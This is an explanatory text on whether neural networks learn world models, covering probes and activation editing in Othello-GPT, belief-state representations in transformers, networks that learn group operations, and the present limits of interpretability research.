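Suppose one of a walker model's activations is the position tracker's count, c. A linear probe can read the square from this number by giving each square k the score kc − k²/2 and picking the square with the highest score. If c is 4, squares 3, 4 and 5 score 7.5, 8 and 7.5, and the other two score less, so the probe outputs 4.

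Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a large enough probe could learn to count the moves.

Even a perfect linear probe shows only that the information is present. If a counter were added to the three-move model without being connected to the forecasts, a probe would read the position perfectly, but the model would still give R a probability of 1/4 after RRRR. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher edits the activations so that the probe's reading changes, runs the rest of the network, and checks whether the output changes to match. Editing the tracker's count changes its forecasts to match, while editing the unconnected counter has no effect. Most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models seemed to contain an accurate board that had no causal role in their output.

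### The first look inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods is Li and colleagues' 2022 study of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network trained on 20 million random legal games. In Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the names of the squares where players moved. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained without any games that open on square C5, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

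Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong about at least 20% of them, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random parameters. Nonlinear probes with one intermediate layer cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but were still wrong about a quarter of the time on the random one. Their accuracy therefore depended on something the trained network had learned.

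Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise use unedited information. They compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, where surface statistics of real games can hardly account for correct moves, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

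### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't compute the colour even if the activations contain both m and t.

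Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% when they were "black", "white" and "empty". The new labels also made it simpler to edit the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

The chapter on this research in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the linear result as answering an earlier worry that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board. That seems right, because who owns a disc depends on a long series of captures, which a weighted sum can't compute from the moves. The episode also shows that a failed probe proves little, since the network had represented the board all along in terms that nobody had tried.

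Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it has the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the moves in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

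### A board built from many small rules

In 2024, researchers traced parts of the network's board calculation to individual neurons, which are single units inside the network. One neuron follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule ignores whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

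Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

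The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with only 0.76% of positions where another pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most positions something else in the network keeps the move available.

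A model that uses a patchwork of rules may still represent the board. A walker model, for example, could store the walker's position correctly and update it with eight separate rules, such as "from square 3, R leads to square 4", instead of adding or subtracting 1. On five squares, the two methods would give identical forecasts, and editing the stored position would have the same effect on both. But none of the eight rules covers a step from square 5 to square 6, so only the model that adds and subtracts could follow a walker onto a longer row.

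### Othello-GPT in 2025 and 2026

The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the model's representation of the board is more unified than the rules that update it. Linear probes describe the board with 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions can be built by combining one set of codes for squares with another for contents. A probe with this structure reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes, and edits based on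 it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games with conflicting rules. In one Othello variant, for example, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe, so the networks didn't keep a separate board for each game.

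In another experiment, the two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98. The same procedure gives 0.68 for random directions, so the fitting alone doesn't explain the match. The network's representation of the board apparently doesn't depend on what the moves are called.

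The network's grasp of the rules is good but imperfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the network's top choice is almost always legal, but that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and moving out of turn.

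Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They left to future work the editing experiments that would test whether any of this affects the network's choices.

### A definition of a world model

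Some of the disagreement over such results is about words. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. Let w be a state of the world and α(w) the data that it produces. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the second part turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if a probe g can recover a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

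g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In practice a good approximation is enough. Without further conditions almost every network would qualify, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add several:

- *Simple maps.* Both g and φ must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g. Otherwise a researcher could call anything the network computes a description of the world, or let a complicated probe do the work.
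- *Learned.* No equally simple function may recover the description directly from the data. This excludes networks that only pass on what they received. For example, a table of which words occur together already contains a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model isn't enough.
- *Emergent.* No equally simple function may recover the description from the output. This excludes cases where the task demands it. A network trained to rate the mood of a text will naturally contain the mood.
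- *Causal.* The description must determine some aspect of the output that varies. This excludes information that the network stores but never uses.

A *causally complete* world model has to determine the entire output, which is a stricter condition. One network, trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, has a neuron that tracks the reviewer's mood. Fixing the neuron at 0 produced negative text and fixing it at 1 produced positive text, so the neuron is causal. It isn't causally complete, because the mood alone doesn't determine the next character. A *local* world model only has to work for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a local model is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

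Under this definition, the position tracker's count is causally complete and emergent, but not learned. It is causally complete because it determines every forecast, and emergent because a forecast of 1/2 doesn't reveal which of the three middle squares the walker is on. It isn't learned because, if the data record R as 1 and L as −1, the position is 1 plus the sum of the moves, which a linear function can compute directly from the input. In Othello, a linear function of the moves can also compute which squares are occupied, but not who owns the discs, so only tracking ownership is evidence of learning.

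The condition rightly excludes this case, because adding up moves is a small achievement. But it also excludes networks that track exactly the right state and use it for every forecast, so they don't count as having a learned world model. Someone interested in what information a network uses may not care where it came from.

The definition covers states but not the rules that change them. A walker model with eight separate rules and one that adds or subtracts 1 could both satisfy it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also don't infer a world model from perfect behaviour. A program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

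### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. In many other processes, the data leave the state uncertain, so the best possible predictor needs a belief, meaning a probability for each state. The standard example is a hidden Markov process, in which an unseen state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces.

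The five-square walker becomes such a process if a recording starts at a random point in a long walk. To update the belief after an R, multiply the probability of each square by the chance of an R there, shift the results one square to the right, and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

| Record so far | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Chance of R next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
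| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| R | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| RR | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| RRL | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| LLR | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two records give the same forecast for the next move but different beliefs. The difference matters one step later, since the chance that the next two moves are both R is 1/8 after RRL and 3/16 after LLR. A network that stored only its forecast for the next move would lose this information.

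Each belief is a list of probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point. In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained transformers on hidden Markov processes and found that a linear map from the activations recovers these points. For one process, called Mess3, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. To reproduce it, a network has to distinguish histories whose beliefs differ only slightly.

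Cao and colleagues summarise two later lines of work. In one, researchers found that the network builds each point by adding small corrections, one for each earlier symbol, instead of updating the belief step by step as in the table. In the other, transformers trained on a limited set of Markov chains could work out the transition probabilities of new chains from the prompt. Balcells and colleagues' results extend the belief finding to general language models that had not been trained on these processes.

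### Networks whose algorithm researchers have recovered

Besides using probes to find quantities, researchers have worked out much of the calculation in a few small networks. One example is addition modulo 113, which networks can perform by combining rotations. Another is composing permutations, which means applying one rearrangement of a list after another. The 120 permutations of five items form a group, and a subgroup is a smaller set of them in which composing any two members gives another member.

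Subgroups make it possible to narrow down an answer step by step. The 24 permutations that leave the item in place 3 where it is form a subgroup, and all 120 permutations split into five blocks of 24, called cosets, according to where they send that item. If the first permutation moves an item from place 1 to place 3, and the second moves the item in place 3 to place 4, then the combined permutation moves the item in place 1 to place 4. Only 24 permutations do that, and a few more facts of this kind identify the right one.

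*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to work out how trained networks solve this task. Researchers generally found algorithms that use the structure of the group, although nobody had described that structure to the networks. But they didn't always find the same algorithm. In 2023 Stander and colleagues explained the calculation through cosets, whereas Chughtai and colleagues had earlier explained it through matrices that represent the permutations.

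Kvinge and colleagues themselves asked which general properties of a group such networks capture. They trained small networks on permutations, modular addition, and the rotations and reflections of polygons, and tested for three properties:

| Property | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order doesn't matter (a + b = b + a) | Are the answers and activations for the two orders especially alike? | Some evidence, but not robust |
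| One element changes nothing (a + 0 = a) | Is the network right about this for elements missing from its training data? | No |
| Subgroups | Can a linear probe tell whether both inputs belong to a subgroup? | Often, but it varies between runs |

In the first test, a network that is always right would automatically give the same answer for a + b and b + a. Kvinge and colleagues therefore compared these pairs with other pairs of sums that have the same answer. During training, a + b and b + a came to agree sooner than the other pairs did, which suggests a separate mechanism. They also compared the subgroup probes with probes for random sets of the same size, and the random-set probes usually did much worse.

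The negative result is harder to interpret, because Kvinge and colleagues couldn't say whether the networks had failed to learn that 0 is special or had learned it without the tests detecting it.

The subgroup probe results also differed between networks that performed equally well. Some networks predicted the group operation accurately even though the probe did little better than guessing. On permutations of five items, the probe found nothing in networks that mastered the task within 20 to 50 passes through the data, but it succeeded on those that took more than 100.

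### Could inspection settle the matter?

Inspection can distinguish between models that give identical answers, such as a stored table and a short program. Editing a model's internals also gives more direct evidence than any score on new sequences. Beckmann and Queloz rely on such evidence when they cite Othello-GPT as a model that tracks a changing world.

However, editing a model's internals shows only what happens in the cases researchers try. The taxi network usually responded correctly when Beckmann and colleagues edited its internal representation of location, but it could track location incorrectly on long rides. Researchers also have to know what to look for, which is easy in Othello and hard in a domain whose structure nobody has worked out. Kvinge and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using trained networks for mathematical discovery.

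Inspection also cannot recover a distinction that the samples never contained. If a count from 1 to 5 inside the network controls every forecast, that count fits the ring of eight squares as well as it fits the row, so the same network would contain a causal world model of either.

No one yet has a full account of the mechanisms inside a large model, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that producing one has proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long made this its main goal, now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed focus partly because of this difficulty and partly because it sees a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain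 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Researchers at Goodfire are more optimistic. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they found that most neurons in the networks they studied have a single identifiable role, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. It is unclear how far this applies to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. Readable neurons also may not be enough to explain what a network does. Short rules describe almost half of the neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT, but when Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for a pattern, the network usually still gave the corresponding move a substantial share of its original probability.
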